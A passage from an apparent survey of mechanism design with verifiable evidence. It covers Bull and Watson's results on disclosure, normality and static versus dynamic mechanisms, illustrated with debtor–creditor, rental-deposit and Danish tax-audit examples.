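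Such payments always exist if no chain of lies leads back to its starting point and the agent values money in the same way whatever the outcome. The designer starts with the types who cannot pass for anyone else and pays them nothing. He then moves back along the chains, paying each type enough that she does not want to imitate any type she can pass for. These higher payments do not tempt the types he has already dealt with, because those types cannot make the claims that earn them. Auletta and colleagues credit Singh and Wittman with the general result that every outcome function is implementable under these conditions. If two types can pass for each other, a payment meant for one also attracts the other. When chains can loop like this, deciding whether there is a rule with payments that works is again NP-hard.

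Singh and Wittman also showed that partial verification may allow a buyer and a seller to trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, which Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved impossible without verification. In an extreme case, the buyer cannot understate her value for the object and the seller cannot overstate his. They can then trade whenever her reported value is higher than his, at a price halfway between the two reports. The buyer could still exaggerate, but that would only raise the price she pays or lead her to buy the object for more than it is worth to her. The seller likewise has no reason to understate his value.

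Verification can also replace payments. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) offers a method for finding the "harmless" types, which a designer can let an agent claim freely even without using payments. The designer then has to prevent only false claims to the other types. The harmless set is usually much smaller if the rule involves chance and honesty only has to be the agent's best choice on average.

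Payments remove some reasons to lie, so they change the condition under which honest rules are enough. Auletta and colleagues first proposed a version of the nested range condition for this case. Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, showed that it was wrong and found the correct condition, strong decomposability. It requires that if one chain of lies leads from one type to another and a second chain leads back, both types can make exactly the same claims. The three-type example meets this condition because none of its chains leads back. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011), in *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”*, accepted the correction, which does not affect their hardness results.

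### Lies that cost something

Many lies are possible but costly. A minor can buy a fake driving licence, and an applicant can pay for coaching in test-taking tricks. In the published version of *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Kephart and Conitzer (2021) assign a cost to each lie. Green and Laffont's model is the special case in which every cost is either zero or infinite.

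In Kephart's example, a seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants to accept the crate unless it is rotten, but can judge it only by its appearance. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. With dyes and scents, she can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30. If the buyer accepts whatever looks fresh or decent, a seller with rotten produce will spend 10 to make it look decent and gain 20 from the sale. If the buyer accepts only what looks fresh, a seller with rotten produce would have to spend 30, which is more than the sale is worth. A seller with decent produce will still pay 10 to make it look fresh, so the buyer accepts the right crates, but that 10 is wasted, whereas type 2's lie in the earlier example wasted no money.

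Kephart found that, without payments, honest rules are enough for all possible preferences only under the following condition. Whenever θ′ can pass for θ″ at a finite cost, passing for θ′ must cost every other type at least as much as passing for θ″. The produce example violates this condition because rotten produce can pass for decent at a cost of 10 but for fresh only at a cost of 30. If all costs are zero or infinite, the condition reduces to Green and Laffont's.

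Payments again weaken the requirement. Honest rules then suffice if it never costs θ more to pass for θ″ directly than it costs θ to pass for θ′ plus what it costs θ′ to pass for θ″. Where this condition fails, honest rules still suffice if no chain of lies leads back from θ′ to θ. The produce example fails both conditions, because 30 is more than 10 plus 10 and a seller can make decent produce look rotten for free.

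But the tests cover every preference a seller might have, and this seller will be honest if the buyer adjusts the prices. Suppose the buyer pays 5 less for fresh produce and 12 less for decent produce. A seller with decent produce gains 8 by leaving it alone and only 5 by making it look fresh. A seller with rotten produce would have to spend 10 on dye to gain 8.

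## Bull and Watson, 2004: what a court can enforce from the documents it is shown

Green and Laffont left open why an agent cannot make certain claims. In a courtroom, the usual reason is that she lacks a document. Most economists who studied contracts had assumed that a court could observe certain facts, which they called verifiable, and that a contract could tie payments to those facts in any way the parties liked. Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, objected that a court acts on the evidence people choose to show it. Whether a contract can tie a payment to a fact therefore depends on who holds the documents and what they gain by showing them.

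### The debtor and the creditor

In Bull and Watson's model, two parties first sign a contract that specifies what payment the court should order for every set of documents it might see. They then do business, and the result is the state, which both of them know but the court does not. Each party shows the court any subset of the documents it has, without seeing what the other shows. The court then orders the payment, which is a balanced transfer: one party receives exactly what the other pays. In their 2007 paper, Bull and Watson allow other kinds of outcome.

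Their example is a dispute over whether a debtor has paid her creditor.

| Document | Who can show it | Exists if she paid | Exists if she did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the creditor | debtor | yes | no |
| Cancelled cheque | debtor | yes | no |
| Testimony of the debtor's friend | debtor | yes | yes |
| Bank notice that the cheque bounced | creditor | no | yes |
| Testimony of the creditor's colleague | creditor | yes | yes |

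Whatever happened, the friend will say that she paid and the colleague will say that she did not. Bull and Watson call such documents "cheap" because they are available in every state. The other three documents are hard evidence.

Suppose a document exists in state a but not in state b. Showing it is positive evidence of a, and not showing it is negative evidence of b. The cancelled cheque is positive evidence that the debtor paid, and its absence is negative evidence that she did not. Positive evidence rules out a state whatever the motives of the person who shows it, but negative evidence is convincing only if someone who had the document would have wanted to show it. In State v. Simons (1845), a man was accused of selling spirits without a licence. The prosecution offered no evidence that he lacked one, but the court concluded that he had no licence because he failed to produce it. A man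 with a licence would have wanted to show it.

### Who has to hold the document

Suppose player 1 has a document in state a, and no other documents exist in either state. The parties want player 1 to pay player 2 an amount t in state a and nothing in state b. The contract can make the payment depend only on whether the court sees the document. If t is positive, player 1 will hide the document to avoid paying. The contract therefore works only if t is zero or negative, so that player 1 does not lose by showing it. If player 2 held the document, any positive t would work, because she would show it to collect the money.

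Suppose the debtor should owe $100 if she has not paid and nothing if she has. The receipt is enough to enforce this, since the contract can require her to pay $100 unless she shows it. The bounced-cheque notice also works, since the contract can require her to pay only if the creditor shows it. But suppose the only document is the creditor's bank statement, which exists only if the money arrived. Showing it would cost the creditor $100, so he won't, and the court will see no document whether or not she has paid.

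Bull and Watson's main theorem extends this to any number of states. Player 1 can receive more in state a than in state b only if she has positive evidence of a, with which she can refute the claim b when a is true, or player 2 has positive evidence of b, with which he can refute the claim a when b is true. In both cases, the player who has the document gains by showing it. If the condition holds for every pair of states, a contract exists that produces the desired transfers.

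To see why the condition is necessary, suppose neither party has such a document. Then player 1 could show in state b whatever she shows in state a, and player 2 could show in state a whatever he shows in state b. Let x be the amount player 1 receives when the court sees what player 1 shows in a together with what player 2 shows in b.

- In state b, player 1 could produce this file by changing only what she shows. For her not to want to, x must be no more than she receives in b.
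- In state a, player 2 could produce it by changing only what he shows. Since he pays whatever she receives, x must be at least what she receives in a.

Player 1 therefore receives at most x in state a and at least x in state b, and so cannot receive more in a than in b.

If each party has the same documents in both states, the argument applies in both directions, so the transfers must be equal. The outcome may therefore differ between two states only if someone's available evidence differs, a requirement called measurability. Friendly witnesses therefore cannot help, however many testify. The same reasoning shows that two equilibria in a single state lead to the same transfer, so such a contract has no bad equilibria.

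To prove that the condition is sufficient, Bull and Watson construct a contract under which the court makes a list of states for each party. A state goes on a party's list if that party has shown every document he or she would have in it and the other party has shown nothing that refutes it. The court then picks the state on each list that is best for that party, and orders the average of the transfers for those two states. Showing another document can only lengthen a party's own list and shorten the opponent's, so neither party can do better than to show everything. When both do so, the true state is on both lists, and the theorem's condition ensures that no other state on a party's list is better for that party.

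In the debtor's case, suppose she has paid and both sides show everything. Her list contains both states, and the better one for her is "paid". The creditor's list contains only "paid", because he would have a bounced-cheque notice if she had not paid, and he has not shown one. Both lists therefore lead to a transfer of zero. If she does not show the receipt, "paid" is no longer on her list, and her list leads to a payment of $100. The creditor's list still leads to zero, so the court orders her to pay the average, $50.

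### How much evidence is enough

Bull and Watson also use this contract to prove what they call the full disclosure result: if some contract can produce a set of transfers, so can a contract under which both parties show everything they have. To work out what is enforceable, an economist can therefore compare complete sets of documents and ignore the ways a party might hold some back. The result does not mean that a court needs to see every document.

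A separate theorem shows that a smaller collection of documents is sufficient for every enforceable contract if and only if it preserves the distinctions that the main theorem relies on. Wherever the full collection lets player 1 prove a against b or player 2 prove b against a, the smaller one must also let at least one of them do so. In the debtor's case, the receipt, the cancelled cheque or the bounced-cheque notice is enough on its own. The smallest sufficient collections never contain a document that exists in every state, or two documents of the same party that exist in exactly the same states. Bull and Watson suggest that this gives courts some guidance on which evidence they can exclude without losing anything.

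### Renegotiation, side deals and discovery

A contract could also threaten both parties, for example by ordering each to pay a charity if their stories conflict. Bull and Watson exclude such threats because the parties could renegotiate after showing their evidence and before the court acts. Both would rather divide the money between themselves than give it away, so the threat would never be carried out. (Work from 2024 describes renegotiation-proof contracts by who can refute which lie.)

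With three or more parties, messages without evidence can work even without such threats, unless the parties make side deals. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Bull and Watson suppose that player 3 should pay one dollar to each of the other two in state a and nothing in state b. The contract orders the payments if at least two players say "a". If everyone tells the truth, no one can change the result alone, so honesty is an equilibrium without any evidence. But in state a, player 3 can offer player 2 $1.50 if neither of them says "a". Player 2 then gets $1.50 instead of $1, player 3 pays $1.50 instead of $2, and player 1 gets nothing.

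Bull and Watson show that cheap documents are again useless if a court or someone else enforces such side deals. The condition on positive evidence must then hold for every group of parties against the rest, and even that is not always enough. Suppose there are three players and three states, and in each state a different player should receive $2 while the other two pay $1 each. The player who should receive the money has no documents, while each of the other two has a document that exists only in that state. Every pair of states then meets the condition. But the two who have to pay could agree to show nothing. To deter them, the contract must give the third player at least $2 when the court sees no documents. The same holds for each player, so with no documents shown the contract would have to pay out at least $6 in total, with nobody paying in. Bull and Watson acknowledge that their model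 probably gives people more room for side deals than most real contracts do.

American law allows each side to request documents from the other, a process called discovery, so the debtor could ask for the creditor's bank statement. If courts could enforce every legitimate request, each party would in effect have copies of the other's documents. Whoever gained from showing a document could then do so, and any transfers that satisfied measurability would be enforceable. Bull and Watson conclude that full enforcement is usually impossible, because the creditor can reply that there is no such statement and the money never arrived. A court that does not know whether the debtor paid cannot tell whether the creditor is hiding the statement or the debtor has asked for something that does not exist. A court can sometimes, however, insist on a document of a kind that it knows always exists.

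### Bond's reply

Bond (2006), in *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, pointed out that the parties to a lawsuit make claims, denials and admissions as well as presenting evidence. Bond showed that such cheap talk can help if the court can impose an outcome that both parties dislike. His example has the same structure as the bank statement case: one party should pay a fine if it doesn't perform a task, and only the other party has the document that proves performance.

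The following contract applies his idea to the debtor, with a payment to charity as the outcome both dislike.

| | Debtor does not admit non-payment | Debtor admits non-payment |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor shows the bank statement | no payment | debtor pays creditor $101 |
| Creditor shows nothing | each pays $150 to charity | debtor pays creditor $100 |

If the debtor has paid, the creditor does better by showing the statement whatever she says. He gets $101 instead of $100 if she says she hasn't paid, and $0 instead of losing $150 if she doesn't say so. She then has no reason to say it, and no one pays. If she has not paid, the creditor has no statement to show, so she admits it because paying $100 is better than paying $150. The contract therefore produces the right payment in both cases, even though no document backs her admission and the creditor, who holds the only document, would otherwise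 prefer to hide it.

This contract would fail if the parties could renegotiate. Suppose that instead of each paying $150 to charity, they would agree that the debtor pays the creditor y. A creditor who has been paid will show his statement only if y is zero or less, and a debtor who has not paid will admit it only if y is at least $100, so no value of y works. Bond proves more generally that messages that require no evidence add nothing if the parties can always renegotiate away from outcomes that are bad for both, even if the parties dislike risk or the court can order things other than transfers.

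Under fairly mild conditions, punishments alone do not help either. Without the admission, the court can see only the bank statement or nothing. Each of these occurs in one of the two states, so the contract has to attach the right payment to each and cannot attach a punishment to either. The admission adds combinations that should never occur if both parties behave as intended, and the contract can punish those. Bond shows that when the court can use both sufficiently strong punishments and rewards and messages that the parties can send in any state, it can enforce every outcome function that satisfies measurability, with no bad equilibria.

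How far Bond's reply limits Bull and Watson's theorem depends on whether the parties can escape the punishment. His own example uses a lottery rather than a charity, which works if at least one party dislikes risk. He interprets the lottery as uncertainty about how the court will rule when the two sides contradict each other. That is more realistic than a forced donation, but parties who dislike uncertainty can also settle out of court, and if they always do, the admission no longer helps.

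### Evidence that proves nothing for certain

In the debtor's case, the documents settle the matter completely, and the contract tells the court how to respond to them. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, dropped both assumptions. In their model, the probability that a document exists depends on whether the litigant's claim is true, and a jury has to decide for itself how to interpret the document.

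Suppose a man is accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m., and a video shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9.20 p.m. He could have driven fast enough to commit the robbery, but the video is more likely to exist if he is innocent. Bull and Watson call this information from the video's existence the face-value signal. His decision to show the video is also informative if guilty and innocent defendants would choose differently. If the jury thinks a guilty man would be more eager to show it, the video may count against him.

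Strangers, who may never have been in a courtroom, can easily misjudge one another. Bull and Watson therefore assume only that each person acts sensibly given his beliefs and that everyone knows this, not that they reach an equilibrium. An innocent defendant may then withhold the video because he fears the jury will see it as a criminal's trick, while a guilty one may show it because he expects it to impress them. If the jury believes that only innocent defendants show such videos, it will conclude that the guilty one is innocent.

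Whether this can happen depends on how much the defendant knows privately. Suppose the video is three times as likely to exist if he is innocent, and one kind of defendant is twice as common among the guilty as among the innocent. Even if the jury thinks that only this kind would show the video, it should still lean towards innocence, by three to two. If no kind is more than twice as common among the guilty, every defendant who has the video will show it. But if some kind is five times as common among the guilty, the jury could lean towards guilt by five to three, and the video may mislead. A defendant who knows for certain whether he did it is the extreme case. This calculation assumes that, given guilt or innocence, the video's existence does not depend on the kind of defendant, and that nobody else can reveal it.

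In the worst case, the jury then decides less accurately than it would have without the video. Bull and Watson use this to explain why American judges may exclude relevant evidence that could mislead a jury. They recommend excluding evidence that is only mildly relevant compared with what the litigant knows privately, and compelling disclosure where a court can check for itself that a document exists. Two weak documents may also be safe to admit together but not separately. However, the argument for exclusion assumes that the judge wants to guard against the worst outcome. In their model, evidence never misleads a jury that correctly understands how litigants decide what to show, so excluding it deprives that jury of useful information.

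### Danish tax audits

Tax returns show how much it matters who holds the document. Under Bull and Watson's theorem, a tax authority can collect more from people with high incomes only if it can refute an income figure that is too low, or the taxpayer can refute one that is too high. An employer who reports wages directly to the authority gives it the first kind of evidence. A self-employed painter's record of his cash jobs is more like the creditor's bank statement, because its holder would lose by showing it.

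Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The first round of audits showed that the evasion rate was close to zero for income that third parties also reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

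Earlier audits and threatening letters had significant effects on self-reported income but no significant effect on income reported by third parties, as we would expect if taxpayers already couldn't hide third-party-reported income. Higher marginal tax rates, which make hiding income more profitable, also increased evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance.

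The study gives good evidence of what audits and threats do because the authority chose at random whom to audit and whom to threaten. But third-party reporting was not assigned at random. People who earn self-reported income may differ from employees in their willingness to cheat, so some of the gap between the two evasion rates may come from that difference rather than from the documents. The gap could also be larger than the audits suggest, since auditors may miss cash income that left no record.

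## Bull and Watson, 2007: when a claim has a fixed body of evidence behind it

Bull and Watson's 2004 theorem covered payments between two parties who both know what happened. In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, they allowed any number of agents, any kind of outcome, and information that only one agent has. They asked how much of the revelation principle still holds when agents have evidence. They also asked when an economist can replace that evidence with a list of the types each agent can claim to be, as Green and Laffont had done.

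### A report cannot take the place of a document

The usual proof of the revelation principle replaces whatever the agent did under the original mechanism with a report of her type. But a report cannot replace showing the rare coin from the archaeological expedition, because showing it is an inalienable action, one that only the finder can take.

In Bull and Watson's model, the designer chooses the allowed messages and how the outcome depends on messages and evidence. Each agent then sends one of these messages and shows an item of evidence from the set available to her type. Showing an available item costs nothing, which Bull and Watson think is a good approximation when the real cost is small. They prefer to model showing the coin directly as the finder's action. One could instead count it as part of the outcome and assume that a man without the coin would suffer an enormous loss from showing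 it, but one would then have to exclude every rule under which someone other than the finder decides whether the court sees the coin.

Bull and Watson's first theorem, the weak revelation result, holds without any assumption about the evidence. If some rule implements an outcome function when all agents act at the same time, so does a rule under which each agent truthfully reports her type and attaches some item of evidence.

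Let m(t) be the message and s(t) the evidence that type t chooses in the old equilibrium. Under the new rule, reporting t′ with evidence e gives the outcome that sending m(t′) with e gave under the old one. Type t can report any type but can attach only evidence she has, so every outcome she can get now was available to her before. She chose m(t) and s(t) then, so she can do no better now than to report t and attach s(t).

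In Green and Laffont's three-type example, type 2 had to claim to be type 3 because only that claim distinguished her from type 1. If we treat such limited claims as evidence and let agents add a free message, type 2 can report her type truthfully and use "I am type 3" as evidence.

### One claim, two possible proofs

The weak result does not specify which evidence a type should attach, and the right choice can depend on the outcomes the designer wants. In Bull and Watson's example, types X, Y and Z all prefer the same outcome. Type X can show only document Q, type Z can show only R, and type Y can show either but not both.

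Suppose X, Y and Z are interpreters in an interview with time for one language test. X speaks French, Z speaks German and Y speaks both. Everyone wants to be hired.

| | X (French) | Y (both) | Z (German) | Test that Y must take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job that needs French | hire | hire | reject | French |
| Job that needs German | reject | hire | hire | German |

If Y took the German test for the first job, Z could claim to be Y, take the same test and get the job. If Y took the French test for the second job, X could do the same. The evidence for the claim "I speak both languages" is therefore a French test for the first job and a German test for the second, and we can't tell which test is needed until we know what the employer wants.

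Whichever test Y takes in the interview, either X or Z could pass it too, so no rule that fixes Y's test in advance can separate her from both. Ignoring the tests and assuming that only Y can claim to be Y would wrongly imply that the employer could hire Y and reject both of the others. Bull and Watson conclude that, without normality, an economist can still study what agents do but has no good reason to name their actions after types.

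### What normality adds

Under normality, every type t can present her maximal evidence e(t). Bull and Watson's strong revelation result shows that the designer can then ask each agent to report her type and attach this evidence, and still implement any outcome function that some other rule implements.

The proof differs from the earlier one in one place. When an agent reports t′ and attaches e(t′), the new rule gives the outcome that t′ received under the old rule, even if t′ used to show something less than e(t′). This could create a new way to cheat only if some type can show e(t′) but could not have shown what t′ used to show. Normality rules this out, because anyone who can present e(t′) can present everything else that t′ can. If an agent reports t′ and attaches anything other than e(t′), the new rule gives the outcome that the old rule gave for m(t′) with that evidence, so she gains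 nothing from this either.

For the job applicant with a diploma and a licence, claiming "I am type c" now always means saying those words and presenting both papers, whether the employer is setting wages, allocating offices or choosing a manager. Likewise, if the interview has time for two tests, Y takes both for either job.

The employer who needs French has no use for Y's German test, but asking for it does no harm. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, sums up the intuition for asking for maximal evidence as "because why not?" An honest agent can always comply, and each additional document may stop someone else from imitating her.

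### From documents to claims

The strong result lets us translate documents into claims. Type θ can pass as θ′ exactly when she can present e(θ′). Under normality, this holds exactly when E(θ′) is contained in E(θ), that is, when θ′ has no evidence that θ lacks. Green and Laffont's nested range condition then holds, because if E(θ″) is contained in E(θ′) and E(θ′) in E(θ), then E(θ″) is contained in E(θ).

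Write g(θ) for the outcome that the designer wants for type θ, and u(g(θ), θ) for how much type θ values it. With a single agent, honesty is an equilibrium if

u(g(θ), θ) ≥ u(g(θ′), θ) for every θ′ with E(θ′) ⊆ E(θ).

Economists call such inequalities incentive constraints. Without evidence, the designer needs one for every pair of types. Evidence removes the constraint for each misreport a type cannot support, because a type who cannot support the claim θ′ cannot get the outcome meant for θ′, even if she would prefer it. As Lipman explains, this simplification works if the designer can punish an "obvious deviation", such as a claim to be θ′ without the evidence that θ′ would have.

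For the job applicant, only the five lies she can support still need a constraint. Types b and d, who have one paper each, must not want to pass for a, who has none, and type c, who has both, must not want to pass for a, b or d. For each of these lies, the applicant holds a document that would refute it, but this doesn't deter her because only she can show it.

Every applicant wants the highest wage she can get, so without evidence the employer can only pay everyone the same. With evidence, the five constraints become

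w(a) ≤ w(b) ≤ w(c) and w(a) ≤ w(d) ≤ w(c).

The employer can therefore use any schedule under which additional documents never lower the wage, as long as it pays nothing to applicants whose documents don't match their claims. It can set the wages for the diploma alone and the licence alone anywhere between w(a) and w(c), in either order, since neither b nor d can pass for the other.

| Wage for a (none) | Wage for b (diploma) | Wage for d (licence) | Wage for c (both) | Do applicants report honestly? |
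|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | yes, even without evidence |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | yes |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | yes |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | no, c hides her diploma |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 | no, b hides her diploma |

If wages can only be 10, 20 or 30, there are 81 ways to assign them to the four types. A mechanism can implement three of these assignments without evidence and twenty with it.

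The same inequality shows that commitment cannot help a tax collector who relies on the sacks of grain a farmer shows him. The farmer can show the same number of sacks as anyone with a smaller harvest, so no rule can charge him more for a larger harvest.

### A lie that the designer can detect but not punish

An employer can turn away an applicant whose papers don't match her claim, and every applicant dislikes being turned away. But Bull and Watson give an example in which no response to irregular evidence would deter everyone who can present it. Type X can show Q or R, and type Y can show R or S. X prefers one of two outcomes and Y prefers the other, and the designer wants to give each type the outcome it dislikes.

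Suppose a firm has a day shift and a night shift. Employees of type X have a first-aid certificate (Q) and a staff card (R). Employees of type Y have a staff card (R) and a forklift licence (S). Type X employees prefer the day shift and type Y employees prefer the night shift, but the firm needs its first-aiders at night and its forklift drivers during the day.

The certificate is maximal evidence for X and the licence is maximal evidence for Y, so normality holds. Neither type can pass as the other, so if we consider only which types an employee can claim to be, there are no lies to deter and the firm can assign the shifts as it likes.

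But an employee can choose to show only her staff card. The firm knows she is hiding something, because everyone has either a certificate or a licence. It still has to put her on a shift. If it chooses days, X will hide her certificate, and if it chooses nights, Y will hide her licence. If it tosses a coin, both will hide their documents, since each would have an even chance of the shift she wants instead of none.

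The staff card shows that someone is deviating but not which type. Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore add a second requirement to the incentive constraints. For every item that is not maximal evidence for any type, the designer needs a response that no type able to present the item prefers to her own outcome. Here, deterring X requires responding to the card with nights for certain, and deterring Y requires days for certain, so no response deters both.

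The firm would have no difficulty if it could forbid employees to present the staff card alone. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) gives two conditions, either of which makes this power unnecessary. The first is that some outcome is the worst for every type, as dismissal without pay might be. Designers who can impose fines usually have such an outcome. The second is that every item is maximal evidence for some type. If some employees had only a staff card, the firm could give the shift meant for those employees to anyone who showed only the card. X or Y might still want to imitate them, but this would show up as a violation of the ordinary incentive constraints.

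A colleague who knows the employee's type can also help. Bull and Watson prove that, if normality holds and at least two agents know the state, the same outcome functions can be implemented with documents as with claims. When one agent presents evidence that fits no claim, the designer ignores her and relies on what the others report. If they are honest, she gets the same outcome as if she had followed the rules. This doesn't work if each agent knows only her own type, because nobody else can supply the missing information.

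For agents with private information, Bull and Watson repair the translation into claims by adding one more report, "nothing". They assume strong normality, which is normality plus the requirement that each agent has some item she can present whatever her type. Showing no documents usually meets this requirement. In the firm's case, both types have a staff card, so both can report "nothing". The model must now assign a shift to this report, and no assignment works. The economist therefore correctly concludes that the firm cannot assign the shifts as it wishes.

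A single extra report is enough even if agents can present many kinds of irregular evidence, because if the response to "nothing" deters every type, the designer can use the same response for all irregular evidence. The extra report is unnecessary if each agent has a possible type whose maximal evidence all her other types can also present. Among the job applicants, type a is such a type, because anyone can show no papers and claim to have none.

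### When one person has to speak first

So far, everyone has sent messages and shown evidence at the same time. Economists call such a mechanism static, and one with several stages dynamic. When agents have no evidence to show, the distinction doesn't matter if the designer needs only one good equilibrium, because an agent can submit a complete plan for all the stages at once. Bull and Watson found that it can matter a great deal when agents hold evidence.

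In Bull and Watson's example, two players know whether the state is X, Y or Z. Player 1 has no documents. Player 2 has document Q in state X, document R in state Z, and both in state Y, but she can show only one. Player 1 should get his preferred outcome in X and Z, and player 2 should get hers in Y.

A dispute over a rental deposit has the same structure. The tenant should get his deposit back if he damaged one room and lose it if he damaged both the kitchen and the bathroom. He and the landlord know what he damaged, but the adjudicator does not. The landlord can photograph any damage, but there is time at the hearing for only one photograph.

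Suppose both sides must submit everything at once. The weak revelation result then lets us consider only rules under which each side reports the truth and the landlord attaches a photograph. Suppose she attaches the kitchen photograph when both rooms are damaged. Now suppose the tenant reports "kitchen only" while the landlord reports "both rooms" and attaches the kitchen photograph.

- If both rooms are damaged, the tenant is lying. He must lose the deposit, or he would have a reason to lie.
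- If only the kitchen is damaged, the landlord is lying. The tenant must get the deposit back, or she would have a reason to lie.

The adjudicator sees the same submissions in both cases, so no rule can deter both lies. If the landlord attaches the bathroom photograph instead, the same conflict arises when the tenant reports "bathroom only".

The adjudicator can solve the problem by making the tenant say which rooms he damaged before the landlord chooses her photograph. The tenant loses the deposit if he admits damage to both rooms or if her photograph refutes his claim. Otherwise he gets it back.

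| What the tenant damaged | He says "kitchen only" | He says "bathroom only" | He says "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | gets the deposit | loses it, she shows the kitchen | loses it |
| Bathroom only | loses it, she shows the bathroom | gets the deposit | loses it |
| Both rooms | loses it, she shows the bathroom | loses it, she shows the kitchen | loses it |

The tenant can do no better than tell the truth. If he damaged both rooms, he loses the deposit whatever he says. The landlord wants to refute any lie and always has a photograph that does so, but she has to hear the lie before she knows which photograph to show, just as the defendant in Lipman and Seppi's lawsuit had to hear the plaintiff's figure before choosing a document.

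If the landlord could show both photographs, normality would hold and the order would not matter. The adjudicator could withhold the deposit from the tenant whenever the landlord showed both.

### One stage or three

Bull and Watson prove the general result that, under normality, a static mechanism can implement whatever a dynamic one can, even if the dynamic one has many rounds in which agents see some of what the others have said and shown.

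In the static version, each agent reports her type and attaches her maximal evidence. The designer then works out the outcome of the dynamic mechanism if each agent had followed the plan of the type she reports. An agent who can present the maximal evidence of t′ has every item that t′ might have had to show at any point, so she could have followed the whole plan of t′ in the dynamic mechanism. If she had no reason to do so there, she has no reason to report t′ in the static version.

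The landlord plans to photograph whichever room the tenant denies damaging. If she can show only one photograph, this plan does not fit into a static mechanism of this kind, because neither photograph by itself proves that she could carry out the plan in every case.

Without normality, Bull and Watson show that three stages are always enough for mechanisms in which each agent decides once what evidence to show:

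1. Each agent privately reports her type to the designer.
2. The designer sends each agent a private message.
3. All the agents show their evidence at the same time.

The designer uses the reports to work out how the original mechanism would have unfolded, making any random choices himself. He then tells each agent only what she would have known when she had to show evidence, and she shows the item she would have shown then. If any agents show something else, the designer finds the one who would have departed from her plan first and chooses the outcome that her departure would have led to. Every way of cheating in the new mechanism therefore corresponds to a way of cheating in the old one.

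The private messages matter because one agent might learn more about another's type from a public report than from the original mechanism, and so have a new reason to cheat. When all the agents know the state, there is nothing to conceal, so the designer can leave out the second stage and make the reports public. In the deposit case, the tenant and the landlord would each say which rooms are damaged, and the tenant would then choose a photograph.

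Agents may therefore need to hear one another's claims before choosing their evidence, but they never need to see one another's evidence first. Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, in which the parties make opening statements and then present evidence. The comparison is loose because lawyers also respond to evidence the other side has already shown.

### Evidence in instalments

Two other pairs of economists reached similar results independently. Deneckere and Severinov (2000), in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs*, studied a single agent who can make some statements freely and others not at all. She makes one statement at a time, but the designer can ask for as many as he likes. She can therefore eventually make every statement available to her, which ensures normality. They prove that the designer can ask her to report her type and then make all of these statements. The same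 inclusion between sets determines which types she can imitate. They assume that some outcome is the worst for every type, so the problem with the staff card does not arise.

Repeated statements also change Green and Laffont's three-type example, in which types 1 and 2 can each exaggerate by one step. If the designer asks for every claim an agent can make, type 1 can no longer pass for type 2, because she cannot say "I am type 3". The designer can then give type 2 the best of three outcomes, type 3 the second best and type 1 the worst. No rule based on a single claim can do this. Type 3 can only say "3", so type 2 would have to say "2" to get a different outcome, and type 1 could get that outcome by saying "2" as well.

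The agent may contradict herself, and Deneckere and Severinov argue that the designer should sometimes reward her for doing so. Their example, adapted from work by Ingela Alger and Ching-to Albert Ma, has a seller with two kinds of customer. Honest customers can state only their true valuation, while strategic ones can state any. A small pack is worth $10 to a low-value customer and $20 to a high-value one, and a large pack is worth $15 and $30 respectively. The small pack costs the seller $2 and the large one $9.

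If each customer makes one statement about her valuation and the seller offers one pack in return, he can sell the large pack to an honest high-value customer for $30. A strategic high-value customer will claim a low valuation and buy the small pack for $10. She gains $10, and the seller earns $8. If the seller instead asks for two statements, a customer who states both a high and a low valuation proves that she is strategic, and the seller lets her choose between the small pack for $10 and the large one for $20. A strategic high-value customer who takes the large pack still gains $10, but the seller earns $11 instead of $8.

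Deneckere and Severinov recognise that rewarding contradictions may be politically or ethically unacceptable. The seller can get the same result by offering this choice to anyone who states a low valuation, since honest high-value customers cannot state one. They also suggest that privacy laws, which prevent institutions from comparing what a person has told each of them, may be useful for a similar reason. This suggestion is much more speculative, because it depends on how many people would never misstate their income to anyone.

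They also considered lies that are possible but costly. If there are finitely many types and every false statement costs the agent something, the designer can make lying as costly as he likes by asking her to repeat the statement. Honest agents incur no cost, so any outcome function can be implemented. This works only if the agent incurs the cost again each time she repeats the lie. A seller who dyes her rotten produce, for example, pays for the dye once and can then show the buyer the same crate many times.

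Forges and Koessler (2003), in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types*, studied several players who can certify some of their information and communicate before playing a game. A mediator can pass messages between them but cannot choose their actions. Forges and Koessler relate many rounds of communication, with one document at a time, to a single round in which players can show any set of documents. They also find that one round is enough under their "minimal closure condition", which requires that a type who can distinguish herself from each of several others, using different documents, can also distinguish herself from all of them at once. Bull and Watson point out that this condition is normality in another form.

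*Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008), the published version of the earlier work, also covers agents who cannot send every combination of their messages. Static mechanisms are then not enough. If the designer has a suitable punishment for each agent, he can let the agents choose from menus of rules and then have a mediator ask each one for certain messages as proof. If he lacks such a punishment for some agent, a dynamic mechanism in which agents reveal their evidence gradually can implement more outcome functions. Deneckere and Severinov see this as a foundation for a theory of debate. Bull and Watson's three-stage result does not cover this case, because their agents decide only once what to show.

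Gradual disclosure can make a suitable punishment easier to find. Suppose an agent learns that she must produce two documents but has only one. She can hide that one too, so the designer needs a punishment that deters every type who might show nothing. If the mediator asks for the first document before naming the second, she will already have shown the first when she fails to produce the second. The punishment for that failure needs to deter only the types who have the first document. She could also refuse the first request, but she would have to do so before knowing whether she could have met the second.

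## 2012: ruling out every untruthful equilibrium

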